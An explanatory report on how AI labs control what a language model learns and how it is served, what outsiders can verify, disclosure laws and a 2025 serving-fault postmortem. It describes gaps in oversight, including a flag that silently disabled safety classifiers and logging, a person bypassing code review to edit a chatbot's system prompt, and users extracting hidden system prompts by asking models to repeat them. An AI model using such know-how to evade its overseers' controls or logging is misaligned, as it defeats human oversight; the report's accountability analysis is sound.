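# Control of a language model's training and serving, and what outsiders can verify

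## From training data to a reply: who can change what

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. The companies that make the models, called labs, decide what a model learns from, which version answers a given request, and what instructions, filters and shortcuts surround that version. Outsiders mostly see only the replies, so they have trouble telling whether a lab has swapped a model, weakened it, or built it on someone else's.

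The core of a model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they then stay fixed until someone replaces them. A lab that wants to change what users get can produce new weights, which is slow and expensive, or change the system around the existing ones, which may only require editing a settings file.

### How a lab makes a model

Training begins with text, which engineers cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). A large model now needs trillions of them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, material from partners, conversations in products such as ChatGPT where users' privacy settings allow it, and synthetic text that OpenAI generated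 with its earlier models. Curators then decide how much each source counts. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they usually give more weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books, and they remove duplicates so that the model does not memorize repeated passages. These choices affect what the model will know and how it will write, but OpenAI's summary does not give each source's share of the text.

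The next stage is pretraining. The software shows the model a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over the whole collection minimizes the sum of $-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole sequence for one open model, whose makers released a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) for every major stage. They pretrained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens, then on about 100 billion more with a large share of science and reasoning, and then extended the length of text it could handle.

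A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The later training stages, together called post-training, turn it into a useful one. In one of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations. This stage taught Evon, the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), to follow requests, call tools, keep up a conversation and answer in the right language and script.

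Reinforcement learning follows. The textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has people compare several replies to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the lab then adjusts the main model to score well with it. Written out, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to request $x$, and the KL term measures how far the model $\pi$ has drifted from its starting point $\pi_0$. The lab picks $\beta$. A small value lets the model move a long way toward whatever the reward favors; a large one holds it close to where it began. The lab also picks the people who compare replies, or the AI system that stands in for them, and writes the rules they follow. In production, the same textbook notes, this pipeline rarely runs once: teams keep revising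 the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models.

This leaves a lab with many checkpoints to choose from. Evon's makers threw away one continuation because of an error in how they had split the data. Later they restarted from an earlier checkpoint because the ones after it showed signs of trouble in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. (A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) A test result therefore applies to a particular checkpoint, and readers have to trust that the lab served that one.

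### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chat app, the app adds the earlier conversation and a system prompt before sending it to a model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's text. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, it found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the user sees at most a change in how the model responds.

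A router then decides where the request goes. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, came with a router that chose in real time between a fast model and a slower one for harder problems, according to The Prompt Index's *GPT-5 System Card Unpacked*. Providers also route requests among pools of servers that are supposed to give equivalent results. An error in this kind of routing was one of three faults that degraded Claude's replies for some weeks in 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

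Safety classifiers are separate programs that check the request, and often the reply as it forms, for forbidden topics. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the two as one set of weights under two names. Fable, for the general public, has extra classifiers that Mythos, for vetted partners, lacks. When a Fable classifier detects a forbidden topic in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sends the request to an older Claude model and notifies the user. This switch to a different model is called a fallback. Programs usually reach a model through an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a named model. There, the default response to a detection is a refusal with a stated category, but developers can ask for the fallback instead.

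*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November 2026 version of Fable, explains that most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Developers can also retune classifiers quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*) but kept the model's name.

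Some limits are built into the model itself. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model so that the company can make it refuse more for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two customers can then send the same question to the same weights and be subject to different limits.

Two other techniques change behavior without a new model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal activity while it runs. If $h$ is the activity at some layer, the software replaces it with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some trait and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An adapter is a small add-on fine-tune. It leaves a large grid of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, giving $W + BA$. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 (about 16.8 million numbers), an adapter of width 8 needs only 65,536 new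 numbers, or 0.4%. The models in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) were trained with adapters like this, with under 1% of the parameters trainable. Their makers then merged the adapters into the weights for serving, which left no separate part to find. Both techniques were on Anthropic's original list of invisible limits for Fable 5, which the company withdrew within 48 hours, as Mowshowitz records in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

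Running a trained model to produce a reply is called inference, and it requires specialized software on specialized chips. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needs its own optimizations. A provider can save money on inference through quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4. The smaller versions are somewhat less exact, and the difference may show only on hard tasks.

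Recent models also work through a problem in text before they answer, and users can often choose how much of this the model does through a reasoning effort setting. The effect of that choice is harder to check because, according to the documentation in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers never receive the raw reasoning, only a summary or an empty field. The model may also call tools such as web search, whose results enter the conversation as more text, and the app controls how the outcome is displayed.

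A lab can make any of these changes for only some users. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, deploy first to small "canary" groups so that a fault affects few people. Companies also split users into groups to compare two versions on live traffic, so two users with the same subscription may be talking to different systems during a test.

The serving stack consists of the parts between a user's request and the reply. Most of it changes much faster than the weights.

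| Control point | What the lab can change | Rough time to change | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | Sources, their shares, filters | Months | A new model name, little about the data |
| Post-training | Example conversations, ranking rules, rewards | Days to weeks | A different manner, perhaps under the old name |
| Choice of checkpoint | Which saved version goes live | Hours | Nothing without an announcement |
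| Router | Which model or server pool gets the request | Minutes | Usually nothing, sometimes a label |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Minutes | A change in behavior, not its cause |
| Classifiers and fallback | Topics, thresholds, the substitute model | Hours for a threshold, weeks for a new classifier | A notice or refusal, if the provider chooses to give one |
| Steering vectors and adapters | Particular tendencies or skills | Days to make, minutes to switch on | Nothing directly |
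| Quantization | Bits per weight | Days | Perhaps faster and slightly worse replies |
| Inference software and chips | Code, hardware, batching | Days | Nothing, if all goes well |
| Sampling and reasoning effort | Randomness, amount of hidden working | Minutes, or request by request | Speed and length |
| Tools and app | Search, memory, display | Hours to days | Often the change itself |
| Test on a share of users | Any of the above | Minutes | Nothing, unless two users compare notes |

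### Why the model name proves little

A response from an endpoint usually includes a field with the name of a model. The provider's software fills in this field, and nothing ties it to the computation that produced the reply, so a dishonest provider could write anything there.

The model field in a response can be misread even when it is accurate. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the field names the model that produced the returned message, even if the customer requested a different one. But a long reply may arrive in pieces, and a classifier may stop it partway, after the opening message has already named the requested model. The developer then has to look further down the response to see that another model finished it. After a fallback, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour without the usual handoff marker,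 though the model field and the usage record still show the substitute. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model served each reply, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. This record is useful, but it presumably depends on what the provider reports.

Researchers study deception by providers as "model substitution", which means serving a different or altered model under the advertised name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a customer who pays for a model that gives each possible reply $y$ to a request $x$ a probability $P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$. The provider may instead be running a smaller sibling, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from a different family, and this need not be intentional. The provider can also substitute only some of the time. *API-TAIL*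 (2026) considers a provider that sends a fraction $\rho$ of requests to a cheaper model, and points out that no single response reveals this, because the expensive model could also have produced almost any sentence the cheaper one does. Any trace would be in the pattern over many replies.

Even an accurate model name does not identify the system prompt, classifiers, numerical precision or reasoning effort, and a difference in any of these can make one deployment of "Fable 5" behave differently from another.

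### Why identical requests get different replies

Users who send the same question twice and get two different answers sometimes conclude that the model has changed. Usually it has not. For each next token the model produces a score $z_i$ for every candidate $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It then draws one token at random using those probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T = 1$, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at $T = 0.5$. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens, a method known as top-p sampling. With a threshold of 0.9, the first two candidates at $T = 1$ stay because their probabilities add up to 90%, and the third is dropped. Anthropic gives 0.99 or 0.999 as its typical threshold, which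 removes only very unlikely tokens. Since each token affects all that follow, one different draw early on can change the whole answer.

Replies to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding another 4, but adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the variation mainly to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference that results can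 change which one is chosen.

He asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of the additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software was slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, it raised the time from 26 seconds to 42, though He had not put much effort into optimizing the code. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change replies, and that the effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of thought.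 So a single changed reply is very weak evidence that the model has changed, and the same noise makes it harder to prove what a server ran.

### What people claim, and who can check it

Arguments about a lab's control over its models tend to run together four kinds of claim, which call for different evidence.

An identity claim is a claim about which model is answering. An example is the claim that an endpoint labeled Llama-3-70B-Instruct runs that model rather than the smaller version with 8 billion weights.

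A constancy claim is a claim that something has not changed over time. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after an interruption, many users thought it had become worse. According to a blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), outside benchmarking showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. If so, the service had become worse although the model had not changed. A constancy claim therefore means little unless it is clear which of the two it covers.

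OpenAI declares that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. The same document lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of its synthetic training data. These statements are consistent because training one model on another's outputs (distillation, in the broad sense) does not copy any weights. "Built from scratch" can therefore mean only that a model reuses no earlier weights, or also that it was not trained on another model's outputs.

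Conduct claims are about how the lab behaves. For example, Anthropic has stated that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. This kind of claim is the hardest to check from outside, because it covers every occasion and the reason for each change. An outsider who gets a bad reply may be unable to tell whether it came from a bug or a deliberate decision to save computing resources.

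How much of this anyone can check depends on their access. An ordinary user sees the replies, their speed and any notices the app displays. A customer who buys access through a reseller must trust the reseller as well as the model's maker, but if the weights are public, the customer can run a copy and compare. Researchers can send thousands of controlled requests, and some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, which carry far more information than the words alone. Invited evaluators get more access. Anthropic, for example, lets outside testers try versions with and without harmlessness training. But evaluators work on the lab's terms and mostly before release, so they cannot confirm what the lab serves six months later. A regulator can require documents, as the EU does with its training summaries. A court can order a company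 to hand over logs, code and internal messages and can question its staff under oath, but only after someone brings a case, and usually about events long past.

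## What labs publish about their own systems

Most of what outsiders know about the controls inside a lab comes from documents that the lab wrote. Labs publish safety frameworks (which describe the dangers a lab watches for and what it promises to do about them), system cards, risk reports, some of their system prompts, and summaries that laws now require. Few readers can verify these documents directly, but they can consider how a false statement would be discovered, which varies a good deal from one document to the next.

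### The controls labs describe

The main control on access to weights is multi-party authorization. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends a design in which nobody has standing access to the most important systems. An engineer who needs access must ask a coworker, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic's policy page has a longer list of security measures, dating from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the list a non-binding plan but said many of the measures were already in place. To reach the weights, an employee would need a hardware security key, a justification and a colleague's approval. Another engineer would review any change to production code, the security team would review changes to infrastructure, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

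In May 2025 Anthropic moved to a stricter level of protection called the ASL-3 Standard. The measures it reported then include two-party authorization, rules for managing changes, and limits on how fast data can leave its network. These limits work because model weights are so large. Stealing a 140-gigabyte model at one megabyte per second would take about 39 hours, which gives the security team time to notice.

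These measures mainly protect against theft. A rule about copying weights does not determine who may swap them in a product, rewrite a system prompt or loosen a classifier. Code review gives more control over such changes because a second engineer sees each one before it goes live, but it works only if every change has to pass through it. In 2025, xAI reported that someone had got around its review process to edit the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy to remove "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its ASL-3 security must stop, though these are the people best placed to alter a model quietly.

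Other labs describe similar arrangements in less detail. In its submission to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a scorecard of AI companies, Google said it may release a model first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users, with some countries and languages following later. This wording does not commit Google to that sequence. Of the 13 companies in the Index, seven described the stages of a release and eight described how they guard against theft of their models' weights. Seven published thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable; xAI did not.

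An outsider can check only a few of these statements. Customers can watch access widen during a staged release. Anyone can compare successive versions of a safety policy, and Anthropic (2026) posts its old versions with the changes marked. Five versions of its policy, 3.0 to 3.4, took effect between February and July 2026. But the evidence that two people approved each access to the weights is in internal logs, which only employees and invited auditors can read. The logs would also have to be complete, because a single unrecorded route to the weights would let someone bypass the rule.

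An episode in 2026 shows that a lab can be wrong about its own controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists weight security and reviews of code changes among the measures that can block a misbehaving model. It also corrects an earlier document. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their replies. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the usual records held no sign of the problem.

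Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as "very low" without considering these platforms. The company now thinks the right rating for that time was "low". Its review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other gaps it does not know about are more likely than it had thought. Readers of the February report had no way to discover that Anthropic had overlooked the platforms, though nothing suggests that it lied.

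Admissions like this are better evidence than reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent them. The same holds for the Fable 5 system card, in which Anthropic disclosed limits that users could not have seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the August report moderately encouraging, assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". That assumption is hard to test. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal documents review the draft, and the review criticized the company for fully redacting one important incident when it could have published an outline. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, can ask for an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web noted in August that it had not done so. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)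 announced changes to the company's controls after a separate set of incidents, and a planned review by METR, an independent evaluator.

Statements about future controls are weaker still. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company describes them as "no hard commitments". The public version is redacted, but Anthropic shares the full text with all full-time employees, its board and the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). This is a modest safeguard, since many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

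### What the Transparency Index measures

The Index is the broadest attempt to compare what labs disclose. A team from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (data, computing power, labor), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Two team members independently judged each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then respond, and each "yes" earned one point.

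The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The table shows scores as percentages of the available points.

| | Average | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31 | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 100 |
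| Size and makeup of the data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Computing power | 26 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
| Basic facts about the model | 38 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Release and updates | 69 | 75 | 88 | 50 | 63 | 50 | 100 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 57 | 43 | 29 | 71 | 0 | 100 |
| Intended behavior | 67 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| All 100 indicators | 41 | 46 | 41 | 31 | 35 | 14 | 95 |

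Companies disclosed least about the early stages of development, where mistakes and shortcuts are hardest to see from outside. Eight of the 13 scored zero for disclosing the size and makeup of their training data. Nine named the company that supplied their computing power, but only two companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed how much the final training run used. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, although a model does better on a test if it has already seen the answers.

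The 69% score for release and updates overstates how open companies are, partly because it includes points for publishing terms of use and a roadmap of future products. Every company earned the point for a change log, but each company chooses what to enter in its log. Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions, so a developer may have trouble telling which version a change affected. A separate indicator covers whether a company discloses the quantization of the model it serves through its main channels. It is one of the few indicators in the Index about the serving stack, and customers would have to take the company's word even for a true answer.

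A high score shows that a company has disclosed a lot of information. The scorers judged whether each disclosure contained enough information, but they couldn't check its accuracy because they had no access to the servers or training records. A company could sometimes earn a point by stating that it lacked a piece of information and naming the supplier that had it. Scores also reflected the effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies prepared their own reports, which scored about twice as high as the six that the team compiled from public sources. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to their first results.

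The fall from an average of 58 in 2024 must also be interpreted carefully, because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made others stricter. Even so, seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, and some had clearly stopped publishing information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also records that only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The scored models date from the first half of 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, for instance), so the scores describe companies' disclosure habits more than their current products.

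A higher transparency score also doesn't mean that outsiders can verify more. Writer scored 72 and DeepSeek 32, but DeepSeek released its model's weights, so anyone who buys DeepSeek-R1 through a reseller can check it against a trusted copy. Writer's documents are fuller, but they don't make such a check possible.

### Published prompts and behavior specifications

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI has posted Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub. System prompts are among the most specific things a lab can disclose. The Index gives a point for publishing the default prompt of at least one channel, so a company can earn the point without publishing the prompts for its other products.

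A published prompt does not prove what text the server inserts, just as the model name in a response does not prove which model produced it. A lab may add tool descriptions, remembered facts about the user, or a warning that appears only when a classifier detects something. It may also give a test group a different version, or edit the live prompt and update the page later or forget to update it. GitHub's record of edits shows when the published text changed and prevents a lab from quietly altering that history, but the live prompt may have changed on another day.

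Users often try to check a published prompt by asking the model to repeat its instructions. If many people get the same long passage in separate conversations, the model is probably copying real text, because invented text would vary. The copy may be incomplete, though, if the operator has told the model to keep part of it secret. Developers can also send the published prompt through an endpoint that does not apply the app's own prompt, then compare the replies with those in the app. A large, consistent difference suggests that the app contains something more, which could be an undisclosed instruction or a search tool. Finding no difference does not rule out an undisclosed instruction, because the instruction might concern a rare topic that the test did not cover.

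OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general specifications of how their models should behave. Among other things, OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Neither document is part of the software that answers a request. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and warns that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

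Specifications are still useful, because they give testers a standard. If the Spec requires a model to put a developer's instruction above a user's, anyone can write a few hundred prompts in which the two conflict and count the failures. Testers can't tell from the count whether training fell short, a system prompt overrode the rule, or the lab trained on more detailed internal guidelines that it has not published. Even if a model passes, there may be an unpublished exception to the rule. A specification also makes it harder for a lab to say afterward that it intended some behavior all along, particularly if old versions remain public.

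### What the law requires

Until recently labs could stop publishing whenever they liked. Four laws now limit that freedom, or soon will.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must publish | What goes only to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025, with penalties due from August 2026 | A summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request |
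| California AB 2013 | In force since January 1, 2026; xAI has challenged it in court | A summary of training datasets | Nothing further |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | A safety framework and related risk documents | Incident reports and company filings |

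The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must fill in a template from the EU's AI Office that covers public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. Wan and colleagues matched their own questions about data to this template and expected the law to raise future scores. The disclosures can be coarse. OpenAI reported "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for GPT-6 Astra, which is the highest band on the form, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

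Outsiders can test parts of a lab's summary of its training data. Anthropic states that website operators can easily identify its crawler, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, so an operator can search the site's logs for visits. The operator can't tell from the logs whether a page was used in training, because a page the crawler visited may have been filtered out, and a page it never visited may have come from a public archive or a licensed collection.

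California's AB 2013 has a similar aim. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including whether these contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and arguing that datasets are valuable because competitors do not know what is in them. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process. xAI is therefore objecting both to being made to publish a summary and to losing its trade secrets.

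On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The ruling leaves the constitutional questions open. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In mid-2026, CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). If xAI wins, the court's reasoning could also threaten other disclosure laws.

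SB 53, also from California, is the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI (the largest and most capable models), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic's framework under the law covers, among other things, how the company protects model weights.

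The law gives a framework more force than a voluntary policy because a lab can be fined for breaking its own published rules, but the fines are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, and the strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A lab can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

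SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). This makes lying in a safety report riskier, though the exemption would probably cover a sincere but mistaken risk rating. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the published and unredacted versions.

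New York will become a second enforcer under its RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. The Act will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Amendments brought it close to SB 53 and, Morrison Foerster notes, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so the state could add requirements without a new statute.

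The four laws cover training data and catastrophic risk. None requires a lab to publish its live system prompt or the numerical precision of the model it serves, or to give notice whenever a router sends a request elsewhere. They therefore do little to help a customer who suspects that a model has become worse.

### Why labs withhold detail

Labs give several reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Wan and colleagues record the same reply from Anthropic, that the information is proprietary and withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that details of training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful material where a crawler will collect it. It also argued that the amount of computing power, though harmless to disclose alone, becomes revealing when a competitor combines it with the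 number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data. Anthropic redacted its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections.

Some of these reasons are good. Publishing a classifier's exact thresholds would help people evade it, and Google is right about combining facts, since engineers can infer a good deal about a design from a few totals. But labs apply the reasons unevenly. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they decline to answer other questions, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights to earn the Index's point for it. The Index team suspects that lawsuits also play a part, because a company that lists its data may be giving evidence to copyright holders, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

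The team's main reply is that IBM earned every point for data and computing power and stayed in business, so secrecy must be largely a choice. IBM is limited evidence for this, because a company with a small model and corporate customers has less to lose from disclosure, and more to gain, than one competing at the frontier. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. A narrower but stronger objection is that trade secrets explain why a lab hides its training recipe much better than they explain why it would not announce that it had changed a system prompt or moved customers to a quantized copy. Neither fact would help a rival much in building a model.

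In the xAI case, critics also dispute who should decide what companies disclose. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal and copyrighted material it obtained from other people. A lawyer quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argued that the companies building these systems should not also determine what the public learns about them. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute asks the court to treat disclosure rules as a way to get accurate information to consumers.

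One compromise is to show the sensitive details to regulators or auditors and publish the rest, as SB 53 does with its summaries of internal risks. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organizations, warns that both laws and voluntary commitments are moving toward private disclosure, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. A regulator who reads a confidential report may act on it, but customers and researchers still cannot compare it with the service they receive.

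## Company reports on failures in serving and control

When a fault becomes public, the company sometimes publishes an incident report. These reports are more specific than a policy or a system card because they give dates, name the affected models and identify the change responsible. Readers can also compare them with users' complaints and the company's first statements.

### Three faults that looked like one

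In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. On September 17, Anthropic reported that it had found three unrelated faults.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4, with the rollout continuing past September 16 |
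| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | August 25 or 26 (the report gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first fault was a routing error that sent some shorter Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

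The share of people affected was larger than these figures suggest. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of hitting the fault if each request had been routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to return to it with the next message. Some users therefore got a long run of bad replies while others noticed nothing, and their accounts could conflict even when accurate. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. The error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

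The second fault was much easier to recognize. A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, so a user who asked a question in English might get an answer with a Thai word in it. A single screenshot of such a reply is decent evidence of a malfunction, which is rarely true of complaints about quality.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token from the most likely candidates. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the software has to sort the candidates across many chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the top ones. In December 2024, its engineers discovered that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes ranked different tokens first, and the engineers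 added a workaround.

In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in the approximate method itself, which returned completely wrong candidate tokens for certain batch sizes and model configurations. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the first is dropped, the software will choose the second 75% of the time. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

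Anthropic's tests missed these failures partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one may barely affect a benchmark score based on the final answer. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported, which made the failures harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with a routine traffic change made that day. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Testing there makes sense because a model can pass every laboratory test even when a router is sending users' requests to the wrong machines.

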